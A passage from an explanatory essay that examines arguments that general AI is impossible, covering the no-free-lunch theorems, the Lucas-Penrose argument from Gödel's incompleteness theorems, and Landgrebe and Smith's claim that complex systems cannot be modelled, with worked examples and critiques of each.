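François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet was arguing against the idea that an AI slightly more capable than people could design a better one, which would design a better one still, until the result was far beyond human intelligence. One of the arguments was that general intelligence does not exist, because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only relative to a particular problem, and that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

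Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long written about such an intelligence explosion, replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Yudkowsky quoted Scott Aaronson's reaction that citing the theorem to show something useful about AI's limits "is not a promising sign". The reply then compares several ways of predicting coin flips:

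- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for a coin that really lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession starts at 50% and learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, for example, that is 5/6. It soon does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can learn any other bias too.
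- A person can also spot patterns in the order, such as heads, tails, tails, repeated over and over. Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads.
- Solomonoff induction considers every possible program that could have produced the flips and gives shorter programs more weight. It can learn any pattern that a short program generates, but it is a mathematical ideal that no computer can carry out.

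Each method on the list does well in a wider range of worlds than the one before it, and does only slightly worse elsewhere. The difference can be measured by log loss in bits, which is one bit per flip for a method that always guesses 50%. Over 1,000 flips of a fair coin, Laplace's rule has a loss of about 1,004 bits on average, against 1,000 for always guessing 50%. Over 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its loss is about 371 bits, against 1,000. Yudkowsky writes that this may not be a free lunch, "but it's not all that expensive".

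People can work on the Moon, though octopuses can't. People evolved on Earth, but physics is the same on the Moon, and past experience is still a guide to the future there. People would also fail in a universe where the past had no bearing on the future, but such a universe is irrelevant to what AI can do in ours.

This reply defeats the argument from the theorem, since problems can be more or less general relative to the world we live in. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen. Chollet had other arguments, such as that human intelligence depends on a body and a culture, and they have to be judged separately.

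Chollet's later work treats the theorem more carefully. In passages that Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Chollet wrote in 2019 that the theorem averages uniformly over all conceivable problems, and that the tasks relevant to our universe don't fit that description. He still held that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but now based this view largely on evidence about people. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, people are quite good at finding short routes, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining stop.

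### Are people general?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, goes further and claims to prove that humans are not general intelligences. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. Humans don't meet this definition because machines already do things that no unaided human can learn to do, such as estimating a person's age from a photograph of the retina or recovering a password from the sound of typing.

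That conclusion follows, but it isn't a limit on machines. A general AI by this definition would be far above human level, and Yampolskiy equates it with superintelligence. An AI that could do all the cognitive work people do would count only as "human-level", and the argument gives no reason to think one can't be built.

Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI containing many algorithms could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by choosing among them, but Wolpert's example of the two scientists shows why it couldn't. A collection of algorithms together with a way of choosing among them is itself an algorithm, so it ties with every other algorithm when all possible rules count equally. Choosing among many methods works very well in practice because real problems are not spread evenly over all possible rules.

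LeCun has been making a similar point about humans for years. In one of his examples, which Yampolskiy quotes, a device scrambles the order of the million or so nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain, always in the same way, from infancy. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. The scrambling loses no information, so a learner without that built-in assumption could still learn to see. A simple neural network in which every input connects to every unit does as well on scrambled pictures as on normal ones. It usually needs many more examples than a network designed for images, though, so the brain's assumption is useful when the fibres are in their normal order.

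The disagreement became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense. According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term really refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't explore enough moves or keep enough of them in memory.

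Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that the human brain and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which can run any program, so in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people invented chess, let alone aircraft, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

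LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They describe universal intelligence, a term from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and they take Hassabis to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. They say people have neither ability, because even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that people feel general because they can't see their blind spots.

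LeCun's side is right on the literal question, because no program can learn every computable pattern, even with unlimited time and memory. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can define a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The sequence is computable, because anyone can generate it by running the program, yet the program gets every digit wrong. This argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, and it doesn't involve averaging over possible worlds.

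But such a sequence has to come from a source that runs a copy of the learner and contradicts its predictions, which most of nature doesn't do. Being able to run any program is also different from being able to discover it from examples. A person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure that someone explains, and this ability is probably the most defensible version of what Hassabis meant by generality.

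The fact that people can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions doesn't tell us whether they are narrow in any way that matters. That fraction gives every function the same weight, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, and nearly all of these functions are patternless tables that no one would ever want to compute. Any physical system, including the best AI anyone could build, can represent only a vanishing fraction of them.

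Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, since the energy available for each would shrink to nothing. That would follow if the tasks had nothing in common. But someone who learns to multiply can solve endlessly many multiplication problems without learning each one separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for a model's capacity.

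The paper recommends building specialists, with separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. A specialist will often outperform a general system that has the same resources, and protein folding is a good example of what a narrow focus can achieve. But this doesn't rule out a single system that does both. The paper describes models that send each query to a specialised part of the network, and it accepts that a combined system could match the protein specialist if it specialised internally in this way.

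This argument doesn't make the authors sceptical about powerful AI. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. Such a system could learn all the cognitive work that people do, so it would more than satisfy the usual definition of general AI. LeCun does doubt that language models will lead there, but for reasons unrelated to the no-free-lunch theorems.

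### General relative to what?

If a learner is only good relative to some distribution of problems, perhaps the definition of AGI should include that distribution. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this proposal. Under its definition, a system is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and limits on computing, memory, data and time. The system must also satisfy nine conditions, including competence across most of the tasks, the ability to learn new ones, and some robustness to small changes in a task.

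Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that don't specify these things are undefined rather than false. Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors unless they specify the tasks.

The claim that AGI depends on the task distribution is reasonable, but Majumdar's theorem for it is weak. The proof takes a system that is good at one task and bad at another. The system counts as AGI under a distribution that contains only the first task, but not under one that contains only the second. Anyone who thinks of generality as competence at many things would reject both distributions as tests of it.

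Majumdar says a second theorem shows that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system stop being AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 1%, the distribution would have to shift by more than four percentage points towards tasks the system fails. A system that fails on 4.99% could lose its status after a tiny shift, but this is true of any definition with a cutoff.

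The theorem on robustness has a similar problem. Under this theorem, a system isn't robust if a change to the tasks makes its performance drop noticeably on any of them, however rarely those tasks occur. The last step of the proof works only if the definition of robustness allows no drops at all. If the definition allowed drops on 5% of tasks, a system whose performance dropped on 1% would still be robust.

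People who doubt that AGI is a meaningful goal can conclude from this that a high score on a set of tests measures performance only on that mixture of tests. The work people do also changes, so a system that suits today's mixture of tasks may be less good at tomorrow's. That is a reason to care about how fast a system learns new tasks, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure progress.

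People who expect AGI have to concede very little to this argument. Once someone has specified the tasks, their weights and the passing score, whether a system qualifies is an empirical question, and the theorems don't imply that it must fail. The usual definition of AGI specifies the tasks roughly, as the cognitive work people can do. It doesn't specify the weights, so two people could disagree about a system that writes excellent software but handles unusual legal disputes badly. They could settle this by agreeing on a list of occupations, for example. Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people vary so much, but a definition can name a particular group, such as well-educated adults.

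The two 2026 papers disagree about whether a definition of AGI should name its tasks. Majumdar says it has to. Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions that do, such as OpenAI's, which refers to most economically valuable work, partly because a system limited to some tasks isn't truly general. They also reject definitions that cover all computable tasks, because no finite system could meet them. Together, these objections rule out any definition that uses the word "general" in their strict sense. This is a reason to choose a better name, but it leaves open what AI systems will be able to do.

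Majumdar also presents a theorem that no procedure can reliably certify that a system is AGI, so no AI could verify that it or its successor qualifies. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem. Under Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems must stay within a fixed budget. A tester can therefore run a system on any task and wait for it to finish. With enough randomly chosen tasks, the tester can estimate the system's success rate as precisely as needed, though no finite number of trials could settle whether a system passes if its true rate is exactly the passing score.

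## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

The no-free-lunch theorems limit people as much as machines. Some philosophers and scientists think Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by contrast, imply that there is a mathematical task at which every machine must fail and people can succeed. Most logicians disagree, though Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion that logicians have since proved from explicit assumptions.

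### The two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting statements, together with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The system proves a statement if it can be derived from the axioms using the rules, and a computer can check every step of a proposed proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms cover adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

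Suppose F is a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel's first theorem is that some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved in F. The second is that F cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the undecided statement to F as an axiom doesn't avoid these limits, because both theorems also apply to the resulting formal system.

The proof uses a sentence, G(F), that means "F does not prove this sentence". Arithmetic has no expression for "this sentence", so Gödel got the same effect with numbers:

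1. Give every formula and every proof its own code number. Checking whether proof number y proves formula number x is then a calculation with two numbers, so a formula of arithmetic can express it. "F does not prove formula number x" becomes "no number y is the code of a proof of formula number x".
2. Some formulas have a blank in them, such as "__ is even". Let diag(n) be the code number of the formula that results when you take formula number n and write the number n in its blank.
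3. Now take the formula "F does not prove formula number diag(__)". It has a code number too. Real codes are enormous, but say this one is 5,000. Write 5,000 in the blank, and the result is "F does not prove formula number diag(5,000)".

By the definition of diag, formula number diag(5,000) is the formula you get by writing 5,000 in the blank of formula 5,000. That formula is the sentence we just wrote, G(F), so G(F) is about itself.

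If F proved G(F), it could verify the proof by calculation. F would then also prove "F proves G(F)", which is the opposite of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G(F), which means that G(F) is true. Showing that F also doesn't prove the opposite of G(F) takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. The logician J. Barkley Rosser later found another sentence for which consistency is enough.

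The second theorem follows because F includes enough arithmetic to reproduce this reasoning, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which no consistent F does.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out the argument that philosophers have discussed ever since:

1. A machine has a fixed number of types of operation and a fixed set of starting assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so the statements that the machine can output as true are the ones that some formal system F proves.
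2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it does not prove G(F), so the machine can't output G(F) as true.
3. We can see that G(F) is true.
4. A mind can therefore do something that this machine can't.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that automatically adds Gödel sentences follows some finite rule, so it has one too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names a definite machine and Lucas then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

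Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He said that people also make mistakes, and that outdoing one machine is a "petty triumph" because another machine might know the answer. Lucas replies that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that even one trivial difference settles it. This answers Turing's point about triumphs, but his point about mistakes is harder to answer, because Gödel's theorems don't apply to an inconsistent system.

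The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, so such a person would be willing to assert anything. Real people, he says, withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He concludes that their inconsistencies are like occasional malfunctions, and that a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's results.

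That isn't true of every self-correcting machine. One such machine could go through all possible programs and claim of each that it will never stop, while also running them all and withdrawing the claim about any program that stops. It eventually withdraws every false claim and keeps every true one. F is consistent exactly when a program that searches F's proofs for a proof of 0 = 1 never stops. In the long run, this simple machine is therefore right about the consistency of every system, and about every Gödel sentence. Its output never shows which of its current claims are final, but Lucas's argument gives no reason to think that people can tell which of theirs are. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine can't be intelligent if we also expect it to be infallible.

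### Knowing that F is consistent

The most common objection is to the third step, that we can see G(F) to be true. Putnam made it in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's reasoning shows us only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F proves this conditional as well. To do better than F, we would have to know that F is consistent. Most people are confident that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms seem obviously true. But a machine that matched a whole human mind would correspond to an enormously complex system, and nobody knows how to judge whether that system is consistent.

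Even a short list of axioms can be hard to check for consistency. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation would show it, and Peano Arithmetic could carry out that calculation, so the system would contradict itself. In 2018 no human mathematician could tell whether the hypothesis was true. An Anthropic mathematician and the AI model Claude proved it only in November 2026, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people can hardly read the proof.

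A defender could say that an idealized mind with unlimited time would always find out whether a given system is consistent. Koellner answers that no machine can do this, so anyone who assumes such a mind has assumed the conclusion. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to conscious computers, has the same gap in its summary of the argument. The summary starts from the claim that insightful people can recognise the consistency of *many* systems and ends with the claim that they can do so for nearly any system.

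Lucas anticipated some of this. He accepts that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but thinks a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, partly because thought would be impossible otherwise. He says Gödel's second theorem prevents a machine from doing the same but doesn't limit a mind that is not a machine. But whether the mind is a machine is the point in dispute. We would also need a reason why a machine couldn't act on informal grounds if they are good enough for a person. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning leaves open the possibility that each of us is a machine but can't find out which one.

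### Penrose and the unknowable algorithm

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). According to Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, the book claimed that computers can never emulate consciousness. Penrose thought it absurd that mathematicians might be following a program too complicated to understand, because they can break every step of a proof into something simple and obvious.

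This confuses a proof with the process that finds it. A program can be too complicated for anyone to fully understand and still produce proofs that are simple at every step. For example, nobody can fully explain how one of today's language models arrives at a proof, but a small checking program can verify the proof line by line.

Penrose is more careful in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he concludes that mathematicians don't establish truths by using a "knowably sound" algorithm. A sound algorithm is one that never leads to a false statement. Critics mostly accept this conclusion. If we knew F to be sound, we would know that G(F) is true, and since F doesn't prove G(F), F wouldn't include everything we know. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

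Penrose finds this very implausible. He argues that F would consist of axioms and rules, and surely we could see that each axiom is true and each rule valid. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that F could be something like a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but one of the "rules" might be about as complex as the brain.

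Penrose also argues that AI engineers know the procedures by which they build their systems, so a robot that does mathematics could work out its own algorithm by studying how it was built. He had neural networks in mind, among other things, and engineers who train language models do have the complete program. But the argument also requires knowing that all the program's assertions are true, which having the program does not establish.

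The logician Solomon Feferman checked the mathematics in *Shadows*. His paper *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) found that the book confuses consistency with a stronger condition, credits one of Gödel's results to Rosser, and credits Feferman with one of Turing's. Penrose also wrongly claimed that adding G(F) to a consistent system always gives another consistent system. A counterexample starts with Peano Arithmetic and adds the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". The new system is consistent, because by Gödel's second theorem Peano Arithmetic can't disprove that axiom. But adding the statement that the new system is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that Peano Arithmetic is consistent too. A system can therefore be consistent without being sound, so knowing that it is consistent isn't enough to trust what it proves.

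Feferman thought that these errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. He also thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but said that Penrose's argument gave no further reason to doubt it. One of his objections was that we can have grounds for accepting G(F) without grasping what F is about. For example, logicians often show that one system is consistent if a second, more trustworthy one is. In his reply, Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections and said that later printings had fixed the main error and that it affected none of his essential arguments.

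### "Suppose that I am F"

Chalmers pointed out that most reviewers had missed a better argument near the end of the same chapter. It doesn't require anyone to look at F and see that it is sound. Penrose restated it in 1996, using "I am F" as shorthand for "F includes every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". In steps, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. The methods of proof that I trust are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. That axiom is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
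3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ includes both, so F′ should prove G(F′).
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this and eventually located the problem in the second step, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. He argued, with help from Daryl McCullough, that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if nobody supposes that the mind is a machine. Consider any reasoner, human or not, who can do arithmetic, is aware of its own certainties, and is certain that they never conflict. Gödel's numbering trick gives a sentence S that means "I am not certain of S". The reasoner can then think as follows:

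1. If I were certain of S, I would be certain that I am certain of it. But S means that I'm not, so my certainties would conflict.
2. I am certain that they don't conflict, so I am certain that I am not certain of S.
3. That is what S means, so I am now certain of S, and my certainties do conflict.

This argument does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that we should give up the claim to know beyond doubt that our reasoning is sound, rather than the idea that a formal system could capture it.

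Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if it covers only claims that a particular program never stops. Suppose a being asserts such a claim exactly when it is true, and privately believes that all its assertions are correct. No contradiction arises, because for this being "I am not certain of S" isn't a claim that a program never stops, so it never has to assert or deny S. If the being were a computer, its Gödel sentence would be such a claim, and a contradiction would follow.

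The example shows that trusting yourself isn't always contradictory, but the restriction causes a problem in the fourth step of the argument. There the mathematician works out that "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". The first half of this claim is about the mathematician, so it isn't of the restricted kind, a claim that a program never stops. If F has to include only claims of that kind, F can leave this one out, and there is no reason to expect F′ to prove G(F′). If F has to include wider claims, the restriction no longer protects Penrose from Chalmers's contradiction.

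Two formal studies also count against Penrose's argument. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the argument needs notions of truth and proof that apply to statements about truth and proof, and that it is invalid in a natural system of this kind. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version. It also describes one reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy works and yields the conclusion that the human mind is more than a machine. But this result depends on what the paper calls a pathological feature of that theory, so it gives Penrose little support.

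Other critics constructed sentences about particular people, such as McCullough's "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." Penrose can't believe it unassailably without being wrong, while anyone else can see that it is true. Penrose objected that his argument is about the methods that mathematicians share, not about any one person's. That describes his argument fairly, but Lucas had argued that a mind can see a truth that a given machine can't prove, and McCullough's sentence puts a given person in the machine's position.

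### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded from his theorems that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical questions that no proof the human mind can conceive will settle. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that an idealized human mind could prove, and that everything such a mind can prove is true. The machine then corresponds to a sound formal system, so by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem there is a true statement that it never produces. The mind can't prove that statement either, because it can prove only what the machine produces, and it can't disprove the statement, because the statement is true and the mind proves only true statements. So if the mind is a machine, there is a question it can never settle.

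Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can answer every mathematical question, but he didn't think he had proved it. He noted that a machine might match the mind even though we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. Such a mind would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and might mistake that inability for having no limits. Feferman also quotes the logician George Boolos, who found it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

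Koellner describes a formal system in which logicians can test all this. It has axioms for arithmetic, for truth, and for what an idealized mind can prove. That mind proves every truth of pure logic, draws every consequence of what it has proved, proves nothing false, and can prove that it has proved something. This is very generous, since most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner is sceptical about the idealization but grants it so that anyone arguing against machines has every advantage. William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's either/or is a theorem of this system. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also settled how three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine fare in it:

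| Claim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealized mind can prove | Consistent with the axioms (Reinhardt) |
| The idealized mind knows that some machine matches it | Consistent with the axioms (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the idealized mind knows to be its match | Contradicts the axioms (Reinhardt) |

Under these axioms, a mind could know that it is a machine but not which machine, much as someone can know that a safe has a combination without knowing the numbers. Lucas and Penrose had good arguments against the claim in the last row, and Koellner suspects that the difference between the rows led people to think they had refuted the claim in the first.

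These results don't show that the mind is a machine. In the richer system of his second paper, Koellner found that neither half of Gödel's either/or can be proved or refuted, and that strengthening the assumptions about provability doesn't change this. Someone could propose new principles that decide the question, but would have to argue for them on other grounds.

### What would follow for AI

Gödel's theorem implies that no machine can prove every truth of arithmetic if it is consistent and never retracts an assertion. The same is true of any fixed list of axioms that a human mathematician might work from. The theorem doesn't establish the further, philosophical claim that minds are not machines. People interested in general AI mostly care whether machines can match human mathematicians in practice, and machines could do so even if Lucas and Penrose were right about idealized minds.

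One reason is that mathematicians rarely need the statements that Gödel's theorems put out of reach. Feferman notes that logicians can carry out most everyday mathematics in fairly weak systems. Another is that programs can change their axioms. A stronger system of arithmetic proves that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, a still stronger one proves the same of that system, and so on. A mathematician who adopts a stronger system needs some reason to trust its axioms, and a computer can be given the same reason. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, adds that today's AI systems can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, although nobody had to build in anything about self-reference.

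The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. Lucas's own paper is less definite, allowing that an artefact might become so complex that it stopped being predictable and answered the Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its makers had created a mind, and would no longer call it a machine. On this view general AI remains possible, but it would have to be more than a program whose parts determine everything it does.

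Penrose's position also leaves room for artificial minds of some kind. As Guerzhoy interprets it, human thought may be a computational process in a wider sense, but not one that a Turing machine can carry out. Penrose expects the explanation to come from a future theory joining quantum physics to the physics of large objects, though he admitted in 1996 that nobody had found it. If such physics exists and brains use it, engineers might eventually use it too. In a 2024 talk, which FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* made available in November 2026, he again argued that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. In an interview summarised by Tubegraph, he describes AI systems as "simple statistical machines".

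Like him, De Toffoli and Duede emphasize understanding. In their recent *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't imply a limit on which statements a machine can establish, which is the kind of limit Lucas and Penrose claimed.

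### Versions aimed at language models

Gödel's theorems are hard to apply to a language model on its own, because it sometimes contradicts itself. The usual approach is therefore to consider a model together with a checking program that lets through only the output it can verify. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that the checker moves the incompleteness elsewhere without removing it. That is right if the checker works within a fixed formal system. But the paper accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it is also modeled as a finite system, so the argument gives no reason to think that people will stay ahead of machines.

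*Provability of Consistency* (2026) claims that Peano Arithmetic can verify its own consistency if we understand consistency as David Hilbert did, as a claim about each actual derivation, and that the single sentence in Gödel's second theorem is a stronger claim. This would weaken the idea that machines can't verify their own reliability, but it doesn't affect Lucas's second step, because Peano Arithmetic still doesn't prove its Gödel sentence.

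*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that an AI system can't match people on every question if it never makes a false claim and people assume it never does. The argument is similar to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. It uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite of what the AI predicts, or runs for ever if the AI gives no prediction. Any prediction would be wrong, so an AI that is never wrong gives none, and the program runs for ever. A person who trusts the AI can work this out and say so, but the AI can't say so without being wrong.

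The person's advantage comes from standing outside the system and trusting it, not from any special human insight. A second AI that trusted the first could draw the same conclusion, and a program that asked the person its question instead would reverse the roles. The paper says it doesn't aim to show a separation between AI and human reasoning.

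## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Lucas and Penrose looked for a task that people can do and machines can't. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue instead that nobody will ever be able to write or train the program that general AI would need. By general AI they mean an AI at least as intelligent as people, or one that copes about as well as people with the problems of the human world. They made this argument in a 2022 book, kept its core in the second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), and defended it again in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

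Their claim isn't about computing speed. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a person living in a natural and social world.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partly, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce what such a system does, however fast the computer is.

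Partial models can still be useful. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare them to a weather forecast, and now describe language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in equations. In a reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) give the example of a nuclear reactor, which is a logic system until it gets out of control and becomes a complex one. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

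- They evolve, gaining and losing elements over time.
- Their elements have different roles, which can change.
- Several basic physical forces act in them at once.
- They are non-ergodic, so averages over their possible states don't predict the path they take.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

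Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of these makes a system complex, and that human intelligence has all seven.

But a system can have some of these features and still have an exact model. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) is a chaotic process. Two starting values that differ only in the tenth decimal place usually give unrelated sequences within about 40 steps. Yet the formula is a complete model of the system. Chaos makes it hard to forecast a particular path far ahead, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building something that behaves in the same way.

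### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The 2026 paper relies mostly on the fourth feature. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Dice are an example, because one die rolled 6,000 times and 6,000 dice rolled once both average about 3.5. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

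The left side is the average over time in a single run, and the right side is the average across all possible runs. The process is non-ergodic for X if the left side has no limit, or if it differs from the right side in more than a negligible share of runs.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with some money, say $100, and tosses a fair coin over and over. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. After two tosses there are four equally likely results:

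| Tosses | Money |
| --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | $225 |
| Heads, tails | $90 |
| Tails, heads | $90 |
| Tails, tails | $36 |
| Average | $110.25 |

The average grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But three of the four players have lost money. In the long run, a single player gets about as many heads as tails, so their money is multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

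The example shows how misleading an average can be, but also that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since anyone can calculate the exact probability of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith recognise this and say that the simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model, and Landgrebe and Smith don't have a theorem about what it is.

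### The step to machine learning

The usual guarantees that a trained model will make few errors on new cases hold only if those cases come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life doesn't satisfy this condition. They say that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so situations will keep arising that the training distribution didn't include, and good results in training and testing don't guarantee good results later. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader, quotes their book as saying that complex systems offer no distribution "from which one could draw adequate samples". Conversation is one of their main examples. After a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so no training set could cover them.

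A process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and keeps tossing it. Over time, each run averages 90% or 10% heads, while the average across runs is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. But the odds never change after the coin is picked, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a good estimate of them within a few dozen tosses. Human life does change, but the evidence for that comes from history and everyday experience, not from ergodic theory. That evidence doesn't show how much of what a system learned earlier still applies.

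The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument had the same gap. The number of possible conversations doesn't settle the question either, because a learner that picks up general patterns doesn't need to see every case. Children learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the sentences they will later understand.

The argument also assumes a learner that stops learning once people start using it. Some methods that keep learning have guarantees that hold even in a changing world, because they don't require a fixed distribution. Suppose 100 forecasters each make 10,000 yes-or-no predictions. A program starts by giving them equal weight, reduces a forecaster's weight after each wrong prediction, and picks whom to follow at random, with probability proportional to weight. With a suitable choice of reduction, its expected error rate is at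 most about 1.5 percentage points above that of the best forecaster, whatever the sequence of outcomes. This doesn't help if all the forecasters are bad, and the program has to find out the right answer each time.

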